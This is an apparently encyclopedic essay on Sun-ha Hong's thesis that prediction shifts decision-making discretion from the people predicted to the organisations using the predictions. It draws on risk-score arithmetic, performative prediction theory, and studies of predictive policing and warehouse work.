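# Sun-ha Hong's "Prediction as Extraction of Discretion" and algorithmic decision-making

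## The paper, its author and the meanings of prediction and discretion

In *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion* (2022), Sun-ha Hong argues that predicting people is mainly a way of moving decision-making power from the people whose behaviour a system predicts to the people who use its predictions. Hong calls that power discretion, meaning the everyday ability to define one's own situation.

Hong writes about predictions made by software that many organisations already use. Police departments estimate where the next burglary will happen, courts estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employers estimate which applicant will stay in the job or how many parcels a worker ought to pack in an hour. Hong is concerned with who gets to decide what once an estimate exists, a question that better data would not settle. Much of the public argument about such predictive systems (the software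 together with the office procedures around it) is instead about their accuracy and whether they treat racial and other groups alike.

### The paper and its author

Sun-ha Hong has two publications titled "Prediction as Extraction of Discretion." The first is a paper on pages 925 to 934 of the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held in Seoul from 21 to 24 June 2022. The second is an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, published online in May 2023. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists them separately in its entry for Hong, and citations should also distinguish them because the texts may differ.

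Hong is a communication scholar. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2016, was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and was teaching at Simon Fraser University in Canada when both pieces came out. He moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in July 2025, with a joint appointment in communication and in data and information sciences, according to *Sun-ha Hong*, a profile from CITAP, a research centre at the university. He takes a humanities approach. On his old faculty page, Simon Fraser University's *Sun-ha Hong*, he warned prospective students that he was probably the wrong adviser if they mainly wanted to solve technical problems in AI. Readers who want measurements of what prediction does in a patrol car or a warehouse will need to consult other researchers' work.

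The paper comes between two of Hong's books, the second not yet written. The first, *Technologies of Speculation* (2020), covers state surveillance, through the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, and the gadgets people use to track their own bodies. Its main claim, in Hong's summary for Simon Fraser University, is that all too often "data generates speculation as much as it does information". Analysts collect more data in order to be certain, but end up with more incomplete material that they have to guess about.

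In a conference paper from October 2020, *The Moralisation of Predictivity in the Age of Data-Driven Surveillance*, Hong (2020) described a growing belief that officials have a duty to predict whatever they can. One of his examples is a questionnaire, leaked in 2017, with which the FBI tried to assess the risk of "lone wolf" terrorism. Its weak indicators included playing paintball and laser tag. Another example is the case of Sami Osmakac, in which the people making the prediction also helped to create the evidence for it. Undercover agents and informants gave Osmakac money, then fake weapons and explosives to buy with it, then training in how to use them, until his behaviour amounted to grounds for arrest.

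Near the end of that paper, Hong wrote that spaces for human discretion and informal norms were being "squeezed out". Two years later, "Prediction as Extraction of Discretion" described the change as extraction. The new word implies that discretion goes to someone instead of simply disappearing, so the later thesis commits Hong to naming who receives it.

Hong's *Predictions Without Futures* (2022), published in *History and Theory* in the same year as the FAccT paper, examines another kind of prediction, the forecasts of intelligent machines that entrepreneurs and researchers have issued since the 1950s. Hong borrows the historian John Tresch's word "cosmogram", a shared picture of the world that gives people common points of reference, and argues that the promise of prediction has become one. People who accept the picture come to see a social problem as something to calculate and control,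 though the control never quite arrives. On this view, it hardly matters whether a forecast comes true. The New Savanna blog post *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022) reproduces Hong's most direct statement of the point, that such predictions serve "to borrow legitimacy and plausibility from the future" and so to license action in the present. Part of the article has aged badly. Hong treated the AI breakthrough as always promised and always deferred, which was easier to maintain in the summer of 2022 than it is now. But the thesis about discretion does not depend on that claim, because a risk score can shift power between a manager and an employee whether or not AI research is advancing.

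*Predictions Without Futures* is also the title of Hong's planned second book, which is meant to join the two subjects. He tried out the connection in a 2024 talk at the University of Michigan, *Predictions Without Futures / Of Cosmograms and Clockwork*, where he linked the technical claim that a model can anticipate criminality or emotion with the habit of treating history as an extrapolation of known technology. The book has not appeared. Hong contributed a short speculative chapter on a billionaire's ten-thousand-year clock to Hogan, Laser and Ongweso's collection *Predictions* (2026), and according to the contributor's note there, he "will one day write" the book.

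### From records to a score, and from a score to an action

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many automated decision systems are designed to solve a prediction problem by learning patterns from a sample of the population and then applying them. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) focus on systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

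To build a simplified tool of that sort, a developer starts with the files of past defendants, which list each person's age, charge and earlier arrests, and whether the police arrested them again within, say, two years. The court cares about new crimes, but the files record new arrests, so the developer chooses to use arrests as a proxy for crimes. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights on age, charge and so on that best reproduce the outcomes in the old files. For a new defendant, the software applies those weights to the person's file and returns *p*, an estimate of the probability of another arrest. Vendors often convert *p* to a score on a scale such as one to ten, or to a label such as "high risk".

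So far nothing has happened to the defendant. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, insist on this point, because it is decisions that have consequences for human lives, and a discussion of "fair prediction" easily loses sight of them. To get from *p* to an action somebody has to draw a line, and the arithmetic of drawing it is short. Let *a* be the harm of detaining a person who would have stayed out of trouble, and *b* the harm of releasing a person who goes on to offend. Detention carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, release one of *p* × *b*. Detention is the lesser harm whenever

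*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose a court regards a mistaken release as four times as bad as a needless detention. It should then detain anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.2. If the estimates are accurate, about four in five of the people just above that threshold would have stayed out of trouble, but the court detains them anyway. If the weights are reversed, the threshold moves to 0.8, which changes who is detained even though the model and the files are the same.

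Data alone cannot supply *a* and *b*, however much of it there is, because they are judgements about whose harm counts for how much. Whoever makes these judgements has considerable power over the defendant, though the judge's screen may show only the words "high risk". Hong calls the court the client of the prediction, meaning the person or body that uses it, and the defendant the target, meaning the person whose behaviour it concerns. The target in this example did not choose the outcome to predict, supply the old files or set the line.

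### What discretion means

The oldest use of the word "discretion" is legal. PBS Wisconsin's *Big Data Surveillance and Race*, a recorded lecture on policing and the courts, gives the standard meaning as an official's authority to "select between multiple, equally-permissible legal options". For example, a police officer who stops a speeding driver may lawfully write a ticket or give a warning. In the essay *Discretion*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what the exercise of discretion is, whether and why a legal system must tolerate it, and which values it threatens and which it protects. He later held, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), that rules are unclear in some cases, and that judges must then choose. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In "Judicial Discretion" (1963), he argued that when the rules don't settle a case, a judge is still bound by legal principles and so is never simply free.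 He later compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. Both Hart and Dworkin treated discretion as a power that belongs to an office.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) moved the discussion of discretion from judges to teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public on behalf of the state. They have too many cases and too little time, their instructions conflict, and their supervisors are mostly elsewhere. So they improvise, believing one story and doubting another, or letting a deadline slide. Lipsky argued that these habits, added together, are the policy that citizens actually get. Workers have some of this latitude by law and some only because nobody is watching them.

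Hong's sense of discretion is wider than either, because it includes people who hold no office. An employee has discretion when she can decide that a slow morning was a careful one and have others accept that description. Nobody delegated this power to her and no statute defines its limits, so she has no obvious court to go to when she loses it.

A hypothetical case shows how much the meanings differ. A woman who receives a monthly benefit spends two weeks in hospital and reports some casual earnings late. The agency uses software trained on records of past overpayments, in which people who owed money back had often reported late. Her score passes the threshold, and her payment stops until someone reviews the case.

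The agency has discretion in the lawyers' sense. Its governing statute says that it "may" suspend a payment when it has reason for doubt, and a senior official decided that a score above the threshold is reason enough. The caseworker has discretion in Lipsky's sense. He can telephone the hospital, accept a discharge letter in place of the proper form, or leave the file alone until Friday. Before the score, the claimant had the standing to say that she had been ill and to have that count as the starting account of what happened. Afterwards, her case starts as a suspected overpayment, and she has to rebut grounds that she probably cannot see.

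The caseworker's discretion and the claimant's can change independently. McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, but that automation rearranges the relations between the traditional actors and so fetters a discretion that the legislature and the public expect officials to exercise. If the caseworker has full power to override the score, much of that worry goes away, but the claimant's position improves much less. She still has to answer to a description that the agency assembled from other people's files, and she now depends on the caseworker's goodwill. If the agency instead uses the same software to renew low-scoring awards automatically, the caseworker loses latitude because he no longer sees those files, while the claimants no longer have to account for themselves in an interview. Discretion has then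 shrunk in Lipsky's sense but, if anything, grown in Hong's, so automation does not always take discretion from the target.

The example also puts some strain on the word "extraction". When the claimant loses her standing to describe her own situation, the agency gains the ability to act on a description of her without asking her. It does not acquire the standing she lost, whereas a mining company acquires the ore it extracts. Her loss and the agency's gain may still be two sides of a single change, which is probably enough for Hong's purposes.

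The example of the claimant and the caseworker is not Hong's. His abstract names two cases, policing and productivity (the prediction of how much work people will do), but not welfare, although welfare screening tools are prominent in the literature on human oversight. Hong counts the police officer, like the manager, among the clients who gain discretion, whereas readers of Lipsky, who included police officers among his street-level workers, will expect the officer to lose discretion to the software. Reading Hong as a defender of professional judgement against the machine would therefore be a more serious mistake than attributing the welfare example to him. His targets are people such as the employee and the city resident. But the terms describe positions, and one person can occupy both. A patrol officer who acts on a crime forecast is its client, and becomes a target when the department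 buys software that predicts which officers will draw complaints.

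## How prediction is said to take discretion from people

Hong gives the whole argument in a few sentences in the abstract of the FAccT paper. What follows is a reconstruction from that abstract, and the numbering and wording are not Hong's:

1. To predict what people will do is to allocate the power to define their situations.
2. New ways of producing knowledge have long redistributed the power to make decisions.
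3. Existing interests decide what a predictive system measures and what stays unmeasured.
4. Making targets more predictable to clients often makes the targets' own lives less predictable.
5. So prediction extracts discretion from its targets and concentrates it in its clients.

The historical premise is the easiest to accept. Factory workers knew better than anyone how long a job took until Frederick Taylor and his followers timed them with stopwatches. Planning offices then had that knowledge too and could set the pace. But this history shows only that power tends to move when knowledge does. The premise about measurement is needed to explain which way it moves. Whoever commissions a system, usually the manager or the police department, chooses what it counts. The argument therefore also depends on the "existing interests" being mostly the clients' own.

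Hong's earlier work on counter-terrorism illustrates how interests shape the measurements. Officials justified collecting data on everybody by claiming that terrorists had become radically unpredictable, but the search was aimed at Muslims from the start. The leaked FBI questionnaire counted a religious conversion as a warning sign, and an internal National Security Agency slide gave its imaginary lone wolves mocking Muslim names, although Hong points out that the phrase "lone wolf" came from white supremacists in the 1990s.

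The FAccT paper's premise about unpredictable lives is compatible with Hong's complaint, in a 2020 paper on surveillance, that people must now learn to live in more predictable and machine-readable ways. A delivery driver who keeps an app open all day, accepts jobs within seconds and follows the suggested route is very predictable to the company, but she still doesn't know what she will earn on a given day.

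### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Hong calls prediction a relational grammar, a set of rules about who may define a situation and who is defined by others. English grammar makes the dog the subject of "the dog bit the man" whether or not any dog bit anyone. Similarly, a risk score puts the court in the position of describing the defendant, whether the score is right or wrong. The idea is probably related to the cosmogram, which in Hong's account governs how facts and values relate.

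The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a defendant whom a system labels as likely to miss his court date because of how others like him behaved, although he fully intends to appear. Suppose the system is accurate in that 30 per cent of defendants with his score miss their date. He may also be telling the truth when he says he will appear, since the other 70 per cent do. Because his statement and the score don't contradict each other, more data about other defendants can't settle which one the court should act on, and the decision falls to the court's procedure.

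This separates Hong from critics whose case depends on error. Wang and colleagues identify recurring flaws in systems that optimise predictive accuracy, and would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them. A developer who did so would have answered their objection, but Hong could still ask who now gets to define other people.

The legal scholars Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove make an argument closer to Hong's. In the abstract reproduced in TeachPrivacy's *The Prediction Society*, they argue that people are losing the ability to author their own future while organisations that make and use predictions gain power to shape it. They also explain that privacy law gives people little help because it lets them correct false records, but a claim about next year can't be corrected when it is not yet true or false. Acting on the prediction may also prevent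 anyone from ever testing it. For example, a defendant whom the court detains until trial cannot show that he would have appeared.

Hong's thesis does not depend on predictive systems making errors, so the many studies that find these systems perform badly do little to support it. It needs evidence about who could decide what before a system was introduced and who can decide it now.

### Ten workers and a forecast

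An invented example can be used to test what takes discretion from people. A shop employs ten people for a fixed 30 hours a week each, or 300 paid hours in all. One week, customers need only 240 hours of work. The shop still pays for the 60 idle hours, which cost $900 at $15 an hour.

The firm now buys forecasting software and writes each week's rota to match expected demand. It pays for 240 hours. Each worker loses an average of six hours, or $90, and the manager chooses how to distribute the loss. She can take six hours from everybody or leave two people with no work. The change has made the firm's wage bill more predictable relative to its sales and the workers' incomes less predictable, as Hong argues in the fourth premise.

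If the firm keeps the software but guarantees everyone 30 hours, it bears the $900 again, even though the forecast is as good as before. It can still use the forecast to schedule a stocktake for the slack week, which costs the workers nothing. A firm with no forecast and no guarantee could send people home whenever the shop was empty. In every case the contract determines who bears the loss, so Hong seems to blame the forecast for an effect of the contract. Scantamburlo and colleagues likewise trace unfairness to the use of a model rather than to the model itself.

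Hong's best reply would be that nobody installs a forecast on its own. Liu and colleagues argue that a prediction system in use amounts to a policy intervention because it changes how decision-makers operate. The shop bought its software to cut hours. The forecast also changes what the contract is worth to each side. Suppose a manager without software notices the empty shop too late to save more than 20 of the 60 hours. The right to cut hours is then worth $300 to the firm in a slack week. With the forecast it is worth $900, so the software triples the firm's financial incentive to refuse a guarantee.

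Even with the guarantee, the workers may also still lose some discretion. The 60 hours were "idle" by a measure that counts only customers served. A worker who spent hers cleaning the stockroom or training a new colleague would not call them idle. If her manager goes by the dashboard regardless of her account, she has lost discretion in Hong's sense even though she kept her pay.

The reply succeeds, I think it fair to say of the example, only by narrowing the thesis.

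Prediction takes discretion from people when they lack the bargaining power to set conditions on how it is used. A strong union or a scheduling law could remove much of the harm even if the forecast stayed in use.

### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

A client can gain discretion without the target losing any, although the word "extraction" suggests a fixed stock that one takes from the other. That picture is nearly right for a single decision, since workers don't set Tuesday's hours if the manager alone does. But forecasts also make new decisions possible. A manager who can now plan a stocktake for the slack week hasn't taken that ability from anyone. Workers could gain in the same way if the firm showed them the forecast and let them swap shifts. Manager and workers could both lose discretion if head office forbade any change to the software's rota. Discretion can also move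 within the client's own organisation. In *Predict and Surveil*, Brayne (2022) found that big data displaced police discretion in Los Angeles to earlier and less visible stages of the work. A client's gain is therefore poor evidence of a target's loss, and a study of extraction would have to measure both.

Some predictions plainly help the people they concern. A medical forecast tests Hong's thesis better than the usual example, a storm warning, because the thesis is about predicting people, not the weather. A patient who learns that her risk of a stroke is 12 per cent on one drug and 8 per cent on another can choose between them, so she is both the target of the prediction and its client. If only her insurer sees the figures, she is just the target. Hogan and colleagues quote a useful distinction from Johnson and Lenhard between predictions that close a future that should remain open and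 predictions that close one that is "dangerously open".

It is harder to say whether school early-warning systems take discretion from pupils. Wisconsin uses one across the state to identify pupils who may drop out of high school. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that an effective system of this kind should make its own predictions wrong, since the pupils it flags would get help and stay. Such a pupil is better off, but the school chose the help, perhaps without asking her, and she may graduate with no more say over her situation than she had before. Graduation rates alone therefore don't answer Hong's argument about discretion.

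Hong claims in the abstract that prediction "often" harms its targets, so the patient helped by a forecast doesn't contradict the premise. The patient's case does raise a problem for the conclusion that prediction is *mainly* a means of extraction, because something can happen often without happening in most cases. To support that conclusion, Hong would need either a count of systems or an argument that the helpful cases depend on unusual conditions, such as a patient's right to see her own forecast and decide what to do about it.

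### Performative prediction and performative power

Machine learning researchers have described part of Hong's argument mathematically. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

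Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and *z* for one person's data, made up of features *x* and an outcome *y*. The loss ℓ(θ; *z*) is the size of the model's error on that person. If *D* is the distribution from which people's data come, the model's risk is its expected loss:

Risk(θ, *D*) = E[ℓ(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*.

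In performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the distribution depends on the model that the organisation deploys. *D*(θ) is the distribution that results from using model θ, and the performative risk is the model's error on the population as it is after deployment:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)).

Now let φ be the model already in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts:

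PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the new model's error on people as they behave today, and a developer reduces it by learning more about them. The expression in brackets is the change in error caused by a change in the people. A developer reduces that by shifting the population towards behaviour the model predicts well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Steering resembles the pressure to live in machine-readable ways that Hong complains about.

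Steering can make a forecast accurate, as the shop example shows. Suppose that long queues drive customers away, so that demand is 120 hours plus half the forecast, and that the firm always staffs to the forecast. A forecast of 300 hours leads to demand of 270. The firm lowers its forecast to 270, demand falls to 255, and both continue down towards 240, where the forecast matches demand exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable when the data that follow its deployment give no reason to change it, and they compare such points to echo chambers. If the firm had kept 300 hours of staff, demand would have been 270, so half of the 60 hours that the workers lost resulted from the firm acting on its own forecasts.

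Performative power measures how far a firm can push people in this way:

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))], summed over every *u* in *U*.

*U* is the set of people who deal with the firm, and |*U*| is the number of them. *F* is the set of actions *f* open to the firm, such as changes to its algorithm. *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s current data, *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and dist is a chosen measure of the distance between them. E is the average over chance, and sup is the largest such effect over all actions. In the shop, if the data are weekly hours and the action is the move from fixed to forecast-based rotas, the average change is six hours, so *P* is at least six.

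The theory also bears on the dispute between forecast and contract. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopolist has the most performative power, outside options reduce that power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. By analogy, the shop could hardly take six hours a week from workers who had an equally good employer next door, whereas city residents have no second police department to turn to.

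Targets can also push back. In a 2023 model of collective action by Hardt and colleagues, a fraction α of a platform's users add an agreed signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in their videos, and pair it with the label they want the platform to learn. If the signal already occurs in a share ξ of ordinary data, it produces the wanted label with probability at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α. If one user in a hundred takes part and the signal occurs in one ordinary item in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 per cent. The basic result assumes that the firm fits the best possible predictor to the data it receives and that users can alter the labels, though weaker versions hold without either assumption. Researchers have studied related strategies for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms.

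Performative power leaves out most of what Hong means by discretion. It measures how far an outcome moves but not in which direction, so six hours lost and six hours gained count the same, and a school that keeps pupils from dropping out may have as much performative power as a shop that cuts wages. The result also depends on which data the investigator chooses to include, and Hong's premise about unmeasured things applies to investigators too. Under the guarantee of 30 hours, the shop's performative power over weekly hours is zero, and the calculation leaves out the worker whose careful week the dashboard records as idle.

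### People who treat a prediction as binding

The formal theory takes people's responses as given. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) examined one such response in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies adapted Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted the participant would take both. Participants knew the prediction was already final, but did not know what it was.

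Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, since nothing the participant does can change what is in Box B. But she may treat her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she does, and thinks the AI is right with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* dollars from taking Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from taking both, so she prefers Box B alone when *p* is above two-thirds.

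In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the certain dollar when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the AI and 15.3 per cent with a random generator. Chatting first with a language model that asked about their decisions made no significant difference. Across both studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of forgoing the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Participants earned 10.7 per cent less if the AI always predicted Box B alone, and 42.9 per cent less if it always predicted both.

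No algorithm predicted anything in these experiments. In the first study, the "AI" followed a script that always predicted Box B alone. Participants in the second study had no information about its record, but on average they expected it to be right about 62 per cent of the time. That is below the two-thirds at which taking one box starts to make sense, and those who took one box did not rate the AI significantly more accurate than those who took both did, so belief in its accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also tie their final choice more closely to the choice they expect themselves to make. A few participants said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI predicted, so they were not deferring to it. Some of the one-boxing may also be confusion, since 15 to 26 per cent gave up the dollar even with a random device.

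A fourth study, with 201 participants, repeated the game for five rounds and revealed the prediction after each. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, more and more of them did. Across both versions of the game, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. In the final round, 30.6 per cent of the participants facing the "both boxes" prediction still took one box, about twice the rate with the random generator in the earlier study.

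The closest match to Hong's cases is a hypothetical job search in the third study, which had 303 participants. An employer has already decided whether to make an offer, based on a prediction of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere. The applicant must then accept or decline an interview with another company. Declining cannot change the employer's decision, so it only loses the applicant a chance at another job. Across this and two similar scenarios, people chose the self-denying option in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's prediction, so the effect is not specific to machines. An applicant who declines gives up an option that nobody took from her, and the employer benefits without enforcing anything. Prediction can thus reduce discretion without an accurate model or a harsh contract, although the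 choices were hypothetical and real applicants have more at stake.

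## What studies of police and warehouse workers show

Hong argues in his abstract that predictive systems in policing extract discretion by design, because existing interests determine what the police measure and what they leave out. He places the prediction of workers' productivity in a long tradition of employers taking discretion from workers to get more labour from them. The journal article's reference list includes sources on Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, the crime-alert app Citizen and the face-recognition company Clearview, and, for work, on Amazon and the South Korean retailer Coupang. The list doesn't show what Hong concludes from these companies, but other researchers have done fieldwork among police officers and warehouse workers.

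The claim about policing would be stronger if residents once had some influence over how the police saw them and lost it when a department began keeping scores. It would be weaker if officers kept treating the same people the same way, or if residents could look up their scores and have them changed.

### Points and patrol boxes in Los Angeles

The fullest evidence on policing comes from the Los Angeles Police Department. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), Brayne did two and a half years of fieldwork there. She interviewed or observed 75 people and rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter. Some divisions adopted new systems during that time, so she could compare their work before and after.

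Under Operation LASER, a programme that began in 2011, officers in one low-income division ranked residents by points. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one more. A man on parole with a recorded gang affiliation therefore started at 10 points, and five stops would raise his score as much as a violent criminal history would, even if none of them led to a charge. One officer gave Brayne the example of stopping the same person for jaywalking one day and for a missed turn signal the next, which added two points. Officers watched and stopped people with high scores more often, which helped to raise those scores further.

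Brayne thinks the point system mostly put numbers on what the police had always done, which counts somewhat against Hong. Local officers already had their list of usual suspects. But the department also sent bulletins about the top-ranked people to officers who had never dealt with them. One officer imagined telling such a person, "I've never really met you before, but I know who you are now." A resident named in a bulletin could no longer meet the police as a stranger and make a first impression. That is a loss of discretion in Hong's sense, though a modest one for somebody local officers already knew well.

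The department's other data systems support Hong better. Police files used to cover mainly people whom officers had stopped, arrested or charged, so most residents could avoid being recorded by staying out of trouble. By the time of Brayne's fieldwork, cameras were photographing the number plate of every passing car, and Palantir software was linking high-scoring people to their siblings, lovers and housemates. One detective was suspicious of people whose names colleagues had searched for many times, reasoning that the police would not keep looking up somebody who was doing nothing wrong. Residents who don't know about these searches can hardly explain them.

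Forecasts about places left patrol officers more discretion. From 2012 the department used PredPol, commercial software that predicts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. Officers began their shifts with printed maps on which small boxes marked the most likely locations, and supervisors encouraged them to spend spare time there. Officers decided what to do in a box and how long to stay. Many told Brayne that they already knew where the crime was. When officers with ten years on the same beat said this, one captain usually asked them why there was still crime there. But on one ride-along, a sergeant drove to a box because its location seemed odd to him, in an area he didn't associate with crime.

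Officers also had a union to protect them, which the residents on the points list did not. Every patrol unit carried a locator that could report its position every five seconds, but the department had not turned the locators on because union representatives objected. Bargaining power made the difference here, as it did with the shop's rota.

Brayne later found that discretion had moved to earlier and less visible stages of police work. Somebody decided that a gang affiliation was worth five points and a stop one. Officers chose whether to fill in a card after a conversation on the pavement, and managers chose which outside databases to buy. Some of the demand came from vendors, whose sales representatives would demonstrate a military use of their product at trade conferences and then ask police departments whether they wanted something similar. Brayne and Christin, who studied legal professionals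 as well as police, add that discretion is less accountable when it is less visible. A resident can at least see and argue with an officer who stops her, but she has no such chance with the people who chose the point values.

### British officers and the freedom to ignore a score

Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019. Their title comes from a chief inspector who wanted an app to direct officers as Uber directs its drivers. It would send them to a hotspot and give them a task there, such as a 20-minute foot patrol. He expected them to resist, because they liked to drive fast on main roads and missed the side streets. He proposed making it a game, with points for visiting hotspots, published scores and recognition from superiors for the highest scorers. In this plan, the officer is a target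 of prediction, much as a warehouse worker is, and the commander is the client.

Many officers were unimpressed by the software. A detective inspector said that domestic violence software had pointed her to people she already expected to offend. Others knew that stop-and-search records over-represent young black men and that forecasts based on them would do the same. The most sceptical said they would turn the software off, or would leave it on to get credit and rarely follow it. These were mostly statements of intention, and Sandhu and Fussey did not report observing patrols, so it is uncertain how often officers acted on them.

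The officers' remedy for biased forecasts was to make the final decision themselves. But the bias they described had entered the records through officers' decisions about whom to stop. Leaving the final decision to officers protects their professional standing and may catch some bad forecasts, but it doesn't give the young men in those records any more say.

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, examined one score more closely through seven interviews in 2018 at a medium-sized English force. A manager had introduced the interviewees as "power users", so they probably liked the system better than their colleagues did. The force calculated each person's score by multiplying two numbers. One estimated the risk of reoffending from the number, timing and type of offences in the past two years. The other added up the harm of all the person's offences, counting, for example, 100 for a murder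 and 40 for a burglary. A person with five burglaries therefore had a harm total of 200 and ranked above a person with one murder and the same estimated risk. If a burglary counted 15, the same offences would put the murderer first. Hong's premise that existing interests shape measurement is plainly right about a score like this, even if the interest in preventing serious harm with a shrinking budget was a respectable one.

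Officers filtered the list by area or age, read the case files behind high scores and kept track of people whom the software ranked low. One woman had appeared on the force's most-wanted list because police had arrested her in a murder inquiry. They had arrested more than 20 people in the case and had not charged her. The score was supposed to count only convictions and cases awaiting a court's decision, so it is odd that her arrest raised it. Officers checked the records and took her off the list.

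Officers still had to answer for ignoring a score. A chief inspector dreaded the day when something went wrong and somebody asked, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Marciniak calls the score an "obligatory passage point", a term borrowed from the sociologist Michel Callon, because officers could disagree with it but had to take it into account. An officer who acts on a high score has a defence if the action turns out badly, while one who does nothing has to justify herself. This makes it easier to override a score by intervening than by holding back.

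Intervention sometimes helped people. After a neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, a high score prompted a second look at the case. The record suggested that the boy who had made the threat might carry it out, so the police put stronger safeguards in place, which presumably made his brother safer. Officers also used the scores to decide whom to offer help with housing or drug problems, although cuts to social services left them with fewer alternatives to arrest and court orders.

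According to Marciniak, Operation LASER and similar programmes in Chicago, Durham and New Orleans had closed by late 2022. But Liberty, a British civil-liberties group campaigning for tighter controls, says on its page *Predictive policing* that the use of predictive tools has grown across the country's police forces.

### Kerala, and what an override gives the resident

*The dialectics of discretion in algorithmic governance and smart policing* (Varghese, 2025) examines a police force in the Indian state of Kerala that wrote its own software. Digital systems there tend to insulate junior officers from the public, behind what Varghese calls a digital façade, and to hide the discretion those officers still exercise. The research ran from August 2022 to August 2024 and drew on official documents and interviews with police and state officials. Commanders care about subordinates' discretion because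 it is a "leakage" in their system of internal discipline, according to *Dr Ashwin Varghese*, a University of Cambridge staff profile.

If a resident used to plead her case to a constable at the station and now submits it through a portal, the constable may have as much discretion as before, but the resident has lost the chance to influence how he uses it. This can happen without a vendor. The Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *Algorithmic Governance and New-Generation Policing in India* stresses that Kerala's police developed software in-house instead of buying it, so this decision-making power stayed within the state. The force is now adding commercial products. According to The South First's *Kerala Police move from tracking crime to predicting it* (2026), the state government approved a data centre in August 2026 that is meant to strengthen predictive policing and will use tools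 such as Tableau and Power BI. Since that centre came after Varghese's research, the study is better evidence about digital policing in general than about crime forecasts.

Using crime predictions doesn't inevitably insulate police from the public. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* describes district officers and victim-protection staff who worked with predictions without becoming more distant from the community. It also found that officers' discretion still mattered in how they used the predictions.

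Residents get none of the discretion that an officer has to follow or override a score. Suppose an officer would stop 10 of the 100 people on a street on her own hunches, and a score would also flag 10, with four people on both lists. If she ignores the score, she stops the same 10. If she acts only when hunch and score agree, she stops four, and if she acts on either, she stops 16. Her right to override the score allows all three policies, but the people on the street don't choose among them and probably don't know which one she follows.

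When an officer disregards a score, it stays in the database, where a colleague may act on it later. The woman on the most-wanted list came off it because someone happened to question her record. To regain discretion in Hong's sense, she would have needed to find out she was listed, give her own account of the arrest, and have the force treat that account as a reason to remove her. In a review of Brayne's book, Karolina La Fors asks whether a person can still oppose an algorithmic prediction and change how the police perceive her future. Studies of officers who override scores don't answer that question, because they examine the discretion of the officers rather than that of the people scored.

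### Braverman and the warehouse rate

Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, made a well-known earlier version of the claim about work in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that an employer buys a worker's time but still has to get work out of it. As long as only the worker knows how to do the job and how long it takes, she controls much of the result. Management therefore studies the job, moves the planning into an office and gives the worker detailed instructions to follow. Because each step now needs less skill, the employer can also hire people for lower wages. Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor, who timed workers with a stopwatch.

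Braverman's theory already contains most of Hong's claim about work. Studies would support Hong if they showed that workers lost control of their pace, or of what counts as an honest day's work, as managers learned more. They would count against him if workers kept that control or foremen had always held it.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon's fulfilment warehouses over two years, interviewing 16 workers and following workers' online communities. Amazon tracks the workers through handheld devices and barcodes on products and badges. The system compares the data from each worker's device with a set pace that she has to keep up. Earlier warehouse studies that Cheon and Erickson review found that managers use the resulting scores as a basis for discipline or dismissal. Fairwork (2024), a project that assesses working conditions, likewise describes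 Amazon workers in Britain who have to meet a target pace set by an algorithm, known as the "rate".

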